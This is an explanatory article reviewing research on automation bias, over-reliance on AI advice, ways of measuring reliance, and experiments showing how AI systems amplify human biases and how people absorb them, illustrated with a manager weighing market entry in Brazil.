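# How AI advice amplifies bias and invites over-reliance in strategic decisions

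## What automation bias is and how reliance on advice is measured

Managers, consultants and foresight teams (people who systematically explore possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for more than one) now ask large language models many of their questions. A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Psychologists and engineers were studying how people use and misuse machine advice decades before these products existed, and most of today's terms and measures come from their work.

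Suppose a manager at a Danish maker of bicycle helmets asks a model whether the company should enter the Brazilian market, and the model recommends entry and lists its reasons. The manager may have already wanted to expand and included only encouraging facts in her question. If so, she shows a cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgement such as overconfidence or, in her case, the search for confirming evidence. The model may also describe the typical Brazilian cyclist as a young professional in São Paulo, because such people wrote a disproportionate share of its training text, and leave out the delivery riders who would buy most of the helmets. This is a demographic bias, a systematic difference in how a person or a system judges or represents people by race, sex, age, nationality, language or a similar trait.

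Now suppose she asks a mildly optimistic question, the AI gives a strongly optimistic answer, and she ends up keener on Brazil than before she asked. Researchers call this bias amplification, an increase in the size of a bias as it passes from people or data through an AI system and back to people. If the recommendation is wrong and she follows it, that is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice, whatever the cause of the error.

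Biased advice and over-reliance can make each other worse, but they are separate problems. A manager who rejects a biased answer has not over-relied on it. Over-reliance can also occur when the advice is unbiased, for example when a manager accepts an answer that uses last year's outdated import tariff.

### Origins in aviation and process control

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Airlines automated their cockpits largely to reduce human error, and nuclear power plants also became more automated. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided the resulting failures into misuse, or over-reliance on automation, and disuse, or neglect of automation that would have helped. At about the same time, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who were studying pilots and students with NASA, gave automation bias its name. They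 and their colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and defined the bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

The errors come in two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or in spite of evidence against it. For example, the manager signs with a Brazilian distributor the model named, although the accounts on her desk show that the firm is nearly insolvent. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the model's answer doesn't mention that Brazil is about to change its safety standard for helmets, so nobody at the company looks into it. Omissions are probably harder to catch in a written answer, since there is no false sentence to disagree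 with.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether such errors are due to the automation or to simple inattention. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this group that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

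Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, so the errors of omission came from having the aid. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The experiment had no unaided comparison for these errors of commission, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions. Overall, though, the aided students got more events right, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, which weakens any case against decision aids based on this experiment.

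In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews and found that the crews made as many errors of both kinds. This may be partly because the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, though busy committee members have other work to do too. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments to that date and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They discussed it together with complacency, in which people monitor an automated task less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

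### Why strategic decisions are a hard case

Skitka's students could have caught every error by glancing at a gauge, but the manager has no such way to check the model's advice. Her company will enter Brazil only once, so she cannot learn from similar cases how often the model gets such questions right. The result will take years to appear and will also depend on the exchange rate and the quality of the local sales team. She will never see what would have happened if the company had not entered.

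The evidence is fairly strong that checking AI advice helps where it is possible. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, for example, a person must either believe it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the route, anyone can check the claim in seconds. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments in which an AI advised people and explained its advice. In five, the person and the AI together clearly did better than either alone, and in all five the explanation allowed such checking. In three more, the pair also did better, but it did so even without the explanations. The pair did not outperform the better of the two in tasks such as predicting share prices, judging loans and pricing apartments,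 which are the tasks most like business.

Late and noisy results also make it unclear what counts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the adviser was the better policy given how well the person could expect it to perform. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, someone who follows it when it is wrong has over-relied by the first standard but behaved sensibly by the second. The second standard is hard to apply to market entry because nobody knows how often the model is right.

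Reliance is even harder to measure in a conversation. A model may give arguments both for entering a market and for staying out, or get the market's size right and the competitors wrong. The manager may reject its recommendation but still adopt its framing of the choice, which makes it unclear whether she relied on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual measures require a single piece of advice and a known right answer. They propose checking instead whether users reach their goals, if necessary weeks later. That is reasonable, but for a decision like the manager's it would mean waiting years.

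Most experiments avoid the difficulty by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. They also tend to use people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had relied on novices. Applying these results to executives and strategy is therefore an inference, though it is sometimes a good one.

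### Weight of advice

For numerical judgements the standard measure comes from research on human advisers. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first expects to sell 100 thousand helmets in Brazil. The model predicts 140 thousand, and she settles on 130 thousand. She has moved 30 thousand of the 40 thousand between her estimate and the model's, so the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

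Is 0.75 too much? The number cannot settle that. If true sales turn out to be 140, she should have moved further. If they turn out to be 110, the advice doubled her error from 10 to 20. What one can ask is which weight would serve her best over many such estimates, and for that there is a textbook answer. When two estimates are independent and neither runs systematically high or low, the mixture with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight of

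s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's errors and s₂ that of the adviser's. With equally good estimators this comes to 0.5, the figure that Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, describe as a rational use of well-meant, independent advice. If the AI's errors are half as large as the manager's, the best weight is 0.8, and her 0.75 is slightly too low.

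The formula's weak point is its assumption that the two estimates are independent. If she typed her own figure of 100 into the question, the model's 140 may be partly based on it, and she gains less from averaging the two than the formula implies.

People usually adjust too little toward advice from other people. Bailey and colleagues give about 30% as the typical adjustment. When they pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, the adjustment rose with the apparent quality of the adviser, from 32% for advisers whose description suggested poor advice to 37% for neutral ones and 48% for those who sounded expert. Some people give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm aversion) and others give it more (algorithm appreciation), but here too the weight alone does not show who is making the mistake.

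The measure has technical faults that matter when comparing studies. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, negative when a person moves away from the advice, and greater than 1 when a person overshoots it. Many researchers cut such values back to the range from 0 to 1. Choices like this can change the result considerably. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When the researchers fitted a weight to all the answers together, it was 0.55 for both a personal AI assistant and a human expert. The ratio above gave 0.41 and 0.44, respectively, after they dropped cases where the advice was very close to the first estimate and trimmed extreme values. If two studies differed by that much because of their methods, readers could easily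 mistake the gap for a difference in how people use advice.

An average can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or that half adopt it outright and half ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this warning from earlier work on human advisers. The difference matters to a company worried about wrong advice, because only in the second case do some people adopt the error in full.

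### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can measure reliance by counting. For example, an AI might answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right, while a user reviews every answer.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user accepts, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5%. With only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so the user corrects four mistakes and introduces four. The pair therefore ends with 80 correct answers, the same as the AI alone. With more than two options, the result could be worse, since a person may see that an answer is wrong and still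 fail to find the right one.

Skitka's students came close to this. Their aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, and together with it they scored 88.67.

The agreement rate alone would not reveal any of this. The user in the table agrees with the AI 92 times out of 100. Another user could agree just as often by accepting all 80 right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, and finish with 88 correct. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis object to studies that report only how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer. They also object to trust questionnaires, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. For example, Skitka's students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions.

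The over-reliance rate also ignores what the person would have answered without the AI. Suppose that for 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, the user had already made the same mistake and keeps her answer. In the other eight cases she was right at first, but she switches to the AI's wrong answer in four. Her over-reliance rate is still 80% (16 of 20), although she abandoned a correct judgement only four times. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures that count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. The first measures how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice, which here is four times in eight. The second measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice.

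Rosbach and colleagues used this stricter measure in a study of 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction in view. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. Comparing that rate with, for example, an 80% over-reliance rate from an experiment that counted differently would not show that pathologists are more careful.

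None of these rates shows why an error happened. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for this reason. It suggests that people rely too much on the machine, which makes more training or stricter procedures seem like the remedy, when several other mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. The objection is sound, and it is a reason to use "over-reliance" only for the act of accepting wrong advice and "automation bias" for one possible cause.

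### Automation bias with current AI tools

The broadest recent assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in it that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". They cite evidence from medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and an experiment in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their text and the opinions they held. They say people follow wrong advice either because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for the result.

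Their main experimental example comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which used a task closer to office work than most experiments do. The researchers asked 2,784 US adults to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled these suggestions, so the experiment measures how people treat output labelled as AI and doesn't test a particular model. Each participant saw ten suggestions. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error or only had to flag it, whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy, and whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all right.

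Participants who had to supply the correction themselves made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the result. The evidence for the effect of the extra work is stronger, because the researchers assigned that work at random. But this effect also fits Alberdi's complaint, since a participant who notices a wrong figure and accepts it to avoid typing a correction is not deferring to the machine.

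Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems, and that few studies have followed users over time. A ten-screen experiment cannot show whether a manager who consults a model every day for two years learns where it fails or stops checking its advice.

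## How small human biases grow when AI learns them and people learn from AI

A manager can follow a model's answer to one question, but over months she can also pick up its biases and apply them to questions she never asks it. The studies described so far mostly measured whether people accept the answer in front of them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured what happens to people's own judgement, using experiments with 1,401 online participants. They trained an AI on people's slightly biased answers, and it became much more biased than those people. Other people then became more biased by working with it. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop.

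### The face experiment

In the main experiment, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each person saw 100 arrays, and exactly half were more sad. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of three percentage points. Much of this bias came from the first block of trials, where the figure was 57%, before falling to 52% in later blocks.

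Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network for image recognition on all 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new arrays, again half sad and half happy. The network classified 65% of them as more sad, so the bias grew from three points to 15. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias. The bias therefore came from the human answers, and the network amplified it.

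Next, 50 new people judged arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, showing no bias. They then judged 300 more arrays with the network as a partner. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time.

More importantly, participants became more biased in the answers they gave before seeing the network's. They answered "more sad" 56% of the time on average, rising from 51% in the first 50 trials to 61% in the last 50. By the end, these initial answers were nearly as biased as the network's.

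Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they did not train a second network on the answers of the newly biased participants. In a second round, the bias might have grown further or levelled off near the network's 65%.

### Why a classifier exaggerates a slight skew

Training rewards a classifier for matching as many of the human answers as possible. People mostly agree on clear pictures, so the classifier learns to give their answer. When a picture is hard to read, its best guess is the answer people gave more often, even if only by a small margin.

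Suppose 35 of 100 arrays are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are hard to tell. People get the clear ones right and call 60% of the hard ones sad.

| Arrays | Number | People answer "sad" | Classifier answers "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Hard to tell | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Clearly happy | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 65 |

People answer "sad" for 60% of the hard arrays, but the classifier answers "sad" for all of them, because that is the better guess for each one. These numbers are invented to match the experiment's totals. The real answers were much noisier and were correct only 63% of the time.

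Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with artificial labels. When they took the correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the network's bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", the network called every array sad. This was its best option because always answering "sad" matches 53% of such labels, while answering "sad" in a random 53% of cases would match only about 50%.

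The network that learned from real people was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people themselves, but its bias was five times as large. A company that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the network and miss the bias.

The face experiment makes it plausible that a large language model would exaggerate a slight human bias when giving strategic advice, but it does not show that this happens. If business writers lean slightly towards expansion whenever the evidence is unclear, a model that always gave the most typical answer would recommend expansion in nearly every unclear case. Actual language models may behave differently, because they usually pick their words partly at random and their developers train them further on people's ratings of their answers.

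### Human partners and false labels

To test whether people pick up a bias from one another in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people, who saw 100 of the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then worked with a partner whose answers came from this second group.

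The researchers misled two further groups of 50 participants about who or what had produced the answers. The last column of the table shows how much more often participants answered "more sad" before seeing their partner's answer than when they worked alone.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
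| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

How often people changed their answers depended strongly on whether they believed they were disagreeing with an AI. When they believed this, they switched about a third of the time, whether or not it was true. The bias in their first answers depended more on the real source than on what they were told about it, although what they were told also had an effect, which grew over time.

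The human group did not enlarge the bias it had seen. However, the human partners had a bias of about five points, compared with 15 for the network, so there was less bias to learn from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are poor at passing on bias.

### Accurate AI and people's awareness of its influence

The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one gave answers that varied widely around the correct figure. Participants decided how much weight to give each program's answer before seeing it, so they could not copy it.

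People's own estimates were 2.7 points too high with the biased program, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Longer exposure had a larger effect in follow-ups with 50 people each, where five blocks with only the biased program produced a bias of five points and five blocks with only the accurate one cut the average error by 3.6 points.

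Even at five points, people took on only a fifth of the program's own bias, and in the face experiment, too, they stayed less biased than the network. The bias in the loop grew when the network learned from people, and it spread to people who hadn't had it when they learned from AI.

Participants misjudged this influence. They reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal influence by both of Glickman and Sharot's measures. This comparison is approximate because it puts a growth in bias and a fall in error on a common scale. Still, if a manager feels that a model she considers unreliable has little influence on her, that feeling is weak evidence that she is right.

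### Gender and race

Sad faces and moving dots have little social meaning, so Glickman and Sharot also tested demographic bias. In a supplementary experiment, people who worked with a biased algorithm came to underestimate women's performance. The main social experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that generates images from text. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. According to figures the researchers cite, men of all races hold about 44% of such jobs in the United States.

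They then showed 100 people sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants next viewed the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, over 100 trials. The other half, the control group, viewed abstract patterns. When everyone repeated the task, the first group chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%, while the control group's rate changed from 28% to 27%.

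The effect is moderate and the groups were small. The researchers also told participants that the images showed financial managers before asking them about financial managers, so some may have answered from the images they had just seen without changing their beliefs about financial managers in general.

A larger project, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), found no such increase across three studies with 1,881 people in total. Participants, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator, viewed four of its pictures for each of 12 occupations. In the most stereotyped version, every physicist was a man and every nurse a woman. A timed word-sorting test then measured how readily participants associated brilliance with men rather than women. This association was no stronger in people who saw stereotyped pictures than in people who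 saw only pictures of objects such as books and phones. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes lowered it, while an even mix of men and women did not.

The two results are compatible. Participants in the Stable Diffusion experiment saw 300 pictures of one occupation and then answered a question about that occupation. Sim and colleagues showed 48 pictures of people, spread over 12 occupations, and measured a much more general association that was already strong. They suggest that such brief exposure may not be enough to strengthen it. Among their participants, those who used image generators more often held more openly sexist views, but that correlation doesn't show which came first.

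Written advice can shift social judgements too. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits for strangers based on photographs of their faces, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers controlled the recommendations, which were single traits in two experiments and short character descriptions in the other two. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions around traits the researchers supplied.

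When they worked alone, participants already chose more stereotypically male traits for men than for women. Stereotyped recommendations widened this gap, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed it. In a replication with 191 people, the gap in participants' choices reached 46% of the gap in the recommendations when these fitted the stereotypes, but only 29% when they contradicted them. GPT-3.5's fuller descriptions made the counter-stereotyped advice more persuasive than traits alone did. In all four experiments, participants chose while the advice was on the screen, so the results show that they accepted the advice, but not that it had a lasting effect on their judgment.

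AI can also reduce a human bias. In a field experiment on recruitment, Mallory Avery and colleagues (2024) found that giving evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments.

### After the AI is gone

A manager who stops using a biased model may keep some of its bias. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. A simulated AI gave the right diagnosis for most images but the wrong one whenever the mix was 40% dark and 60% light. People who worked alone got only about 6% of these images wrong.

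In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misdiagnosed 35% of the 40/60 images. After the researchers took the AI away, the same people still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither the rule nor the AI had given an answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five such images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for the others.

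The effect was stronger in another experiment, with 197 people, even though on-screen messages told participants when the AI was off. The group that used the AI first had an error rate on the 40/60 images of 37% with the AI and 33% after it was turned off, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second group, which started without the AI, got 7% wrong alone and then 37% with the AI, so having just done the task well by themselves did not protect them. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not protect everyone either, since 81% of the participants in this experiment said they had detected some in its recommendations.

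People were probably divided in how often they repeated the AI's mistake. Individual error rates varied so widely around the 33% average that some people must have repeated it most of the time, while many others rarely or never did.

The finding has held up in later work by the same researchers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three more experiments with the same kind of task. A warning about AI errors reduced the bias that people kept after using the AI, but people who had used it still made more errors than those who had worked alone throughout. Replication by an independent team using a different task would strengthen the case. The closest evidence from practice is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute cite, of clinicians whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

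How long an inherited bias lasts is unknown. Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper refers to influence "in the long term", but its participants did the unaided task straight after the aided one. Glickman and Sharot leave the question to future research.

### From repeated tasks to strategic advice

Participants in these experiments made dozens or hundreds of similar judgements with an AI that erred in the same direction throughout. A manager considering whether to enter Brazil may ask a model about it five times, in different words, and get long answers that don't all lean the same way. The face experiment suggests that repetition matters. In the first 50 trials with the network, people's own answers were only about one point more biased than before, and most of the effect came later. One conversation about market entry is therefore unlikely to change how a manager judges markets in general, though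 it may well change what she decides about Brazil.

The results apply better to some other strategy work, such as using a model to sort hundreds of news items into threats and opportunities, which is quite similar to the face task. If the model consistently treats unclear items as threats, an analyst who uses it could learn to do the same. She would also have less chance of correcting herself than Vicente and Matute's participants, who had the evidence in front of them. But she would know her industry, whereas they had only just learned about a fictitious disease.

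*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased output shapes people's decisions, which then enter the text and feedback used to train the next model, making each generation of models more biased than the last. As evidence that people absorb such biases, the paper cites experiments in which people hiring with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences. It does not measure the full loop from model to people and back to model.

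*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked outside the laboratory for evidence that people learn bias from AI, using Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Spiro gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their errors were also highly correlated, at 0.77 on average, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

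Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single adviser, but part of the correlation between their errors comes from how he measures error. He subtracts the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view of the world. The models' shared lean towards yes is better evidence of a common bias, and a reason not to treat a second model's agreement as an independent opinion.

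If forecasters had absorbed the models' bias, their predictions should have moved towards the models' answers once ChatGPT was available. On 179 questions open before and after its launch in November 2022, they did move that way, but Spiro found that the forecasts becoming more accurate could explain the shift. After he adjusted for that, a forecast that had been ten points from the models' answer moved an estimated 0.2 points towards it, with a margin of error that included zero.

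This is weak evidence against the loop. Spiro calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters are also far more accurate than the models he tested, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models. The later forecasts date from as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, and he compared them with answers from models that did not exist then.

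## Why people accept wrong answers from AI: the cognitive surrender experiments

Unlike the Metaculus forecasters, people who ask a chatbot for help often know less about the question than the chatbot can tell them, and they get a fluent explanation within seconds. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, on what people do when such a reply is wrong. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Shaw and Nave recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. They concluded that people often adopt an AI answer as their own with almost no scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender.

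### Seven puzzles and a rigged assistant

The experiments used puzzles like this one: if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget and all 100 work at the same time, but the answer that comes to mind is 100 minutes.

This puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first impression. The standard questions are now too famous to work well. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found that over half of 142 online volunteers had already seen at least one of them. Shaw and Nave therefore used seven reworded puzzles.

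In Study 1, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Those with the chat window could ignore it or ask it anything. But if they asked about the puzzle they were working on, hidden instructions made the model give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

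People with a chat window opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the assistant 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the assistant had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The chat-window figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat.

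The 79.8% figure overstates how much the assistant's wrong answers hurt accuracy. Those answers were always the ones people find tempting anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. On puzzles where the assistant had a wrong answer, people opened the chat 52.8% of the time and followed the answer in 79.8% of those cases, or on about 42% of these puzzles. Yet their accuracy was only 14.3 points lower than without AI, so about a third of the wrong answers they took from the assistant replaced a right one. In the other cases they would probably have made the same mistake alone, like a manager who already wants to enter Brazil and asks a model that agrees with her.

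The assistant may also have made people more confident in mistakes they would have made without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 77.0 with the assistant and 65.3 without it. Some of this increase was justified, since accuracy also rose, but only by five or six percentage points, to about 51% of puzzles solved. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

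An independent team, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), found a larger effect in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did, whether they had asked for the advice or it simply appeared on the screen. They answered more questions, were right about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was wrong by design, these experiments cannot show whether AI helps on balance. They do show, as the puzzle experiments could not, that AI advice can discourage people from admitting they don't know. This matters for strategic decisions because "we don't know yet" may be the best answer anyone can give about the Brazilian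 helmet market.

### Time pressure, bonuses and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people rely on AI more when they are short of time. All 485 participants had the assistant on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and served as the unaided baseline. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no limit.

The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people did not use the assistant more. They opened the chat for 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it, and followed wrong advice at similar rates, 72.3% and 74.6%. Whether the advice was right or wrong affected accuracy about equally with and without the limit. Among people who used the chat at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of puzzles when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% for those with no limit.

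When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they estimated that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. However, the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a tenfold increase.

Study 3 tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Roughly half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

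Wrong advice still hurt people who received the bonus and feedback. They solved 64.2% of puzzles without AI but only 45.5% when the assistant was wrong. That 19-point drop was, if anything, larger than the 12-point drop in the group without rewards, because motivated people solved more puzzles without AI to begin with.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A bonus alone had no consistent effect in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, which is some reason to think the feedback mattered more. If it did, the result gives little reassurance about the helmet manager, who will not learn for years whether the model was right about Brazil.

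### Who followed wrong advice

Three traits predicted who accepted wrong answers in the pooled data. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it, compared with people of average trust. A similarly strong need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, was associated with roughly half the odds. High fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was associated with odds almost two thirds lower. The researchers measured fluid intelligence with a two-minute test.

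Trust was the most consistent predictor of the three. In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence significantly predicted whether people followed the assistant once they had opened the chat. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so those who had just caught the assistant in a mistake may have reported less trust as a result. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes a week earlier, and they too found that sceptics caught more errors. The link between trust and over-reliance is therefore probably real, though its size in the puzzle experiments may be inflated.

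### System 3 and automation bias

Shaw and Nave present their results as evidence for a new theory of thinking. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), a distinction Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that an AI performs outside the brain. They argue that it can supply an answer before intuition does, make deliberation seem unnecessary, or prompt deliberation by pointing out a contradiction.

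The theory separates cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a specific task to a tool but goes on reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person stays in charge. The manager is offloading if she asks a model to convert Brazilian prices into kroner and then decides for herself whether the helmets would sell, but she has surrendered if she asks it whether to enter Brazil and adopts the answer.

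Shaw and Nave draw that line in a questionable way, although it is clear in principle. When the assistant was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and correcting it as offloading. Surrender made up 73.2% of cases and offloading 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who had already settled on 100 minutes before opening the chat counts as having surrendered, although the assistant replaced none of her thinking, and so does someone who tried to check the answer and failed. Someone who ignored the assistant and solved the puzzle alone counts as offloading, although she hardly offloaded anything. Recording people's own answers before they opened the chat would have resolved many of these cases.

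Shaw and Nave say that automation bias covers specific errors, while surrender is a broader habit of dependence in which people stop deliberating. But Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues had already defined automation bias more broadly than that, and following a wrong answer is plainly an error of commission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias, and the same preference would explain much of what happened with the puzzles.

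But the experiments do add to the older research on automation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. That explanation fits a pilot watching several gauges better than it fits the puzzle experiments, where participants had one short problem and, in most conditions, as much time as they liked. They could have checked the answer but often seem not to have.

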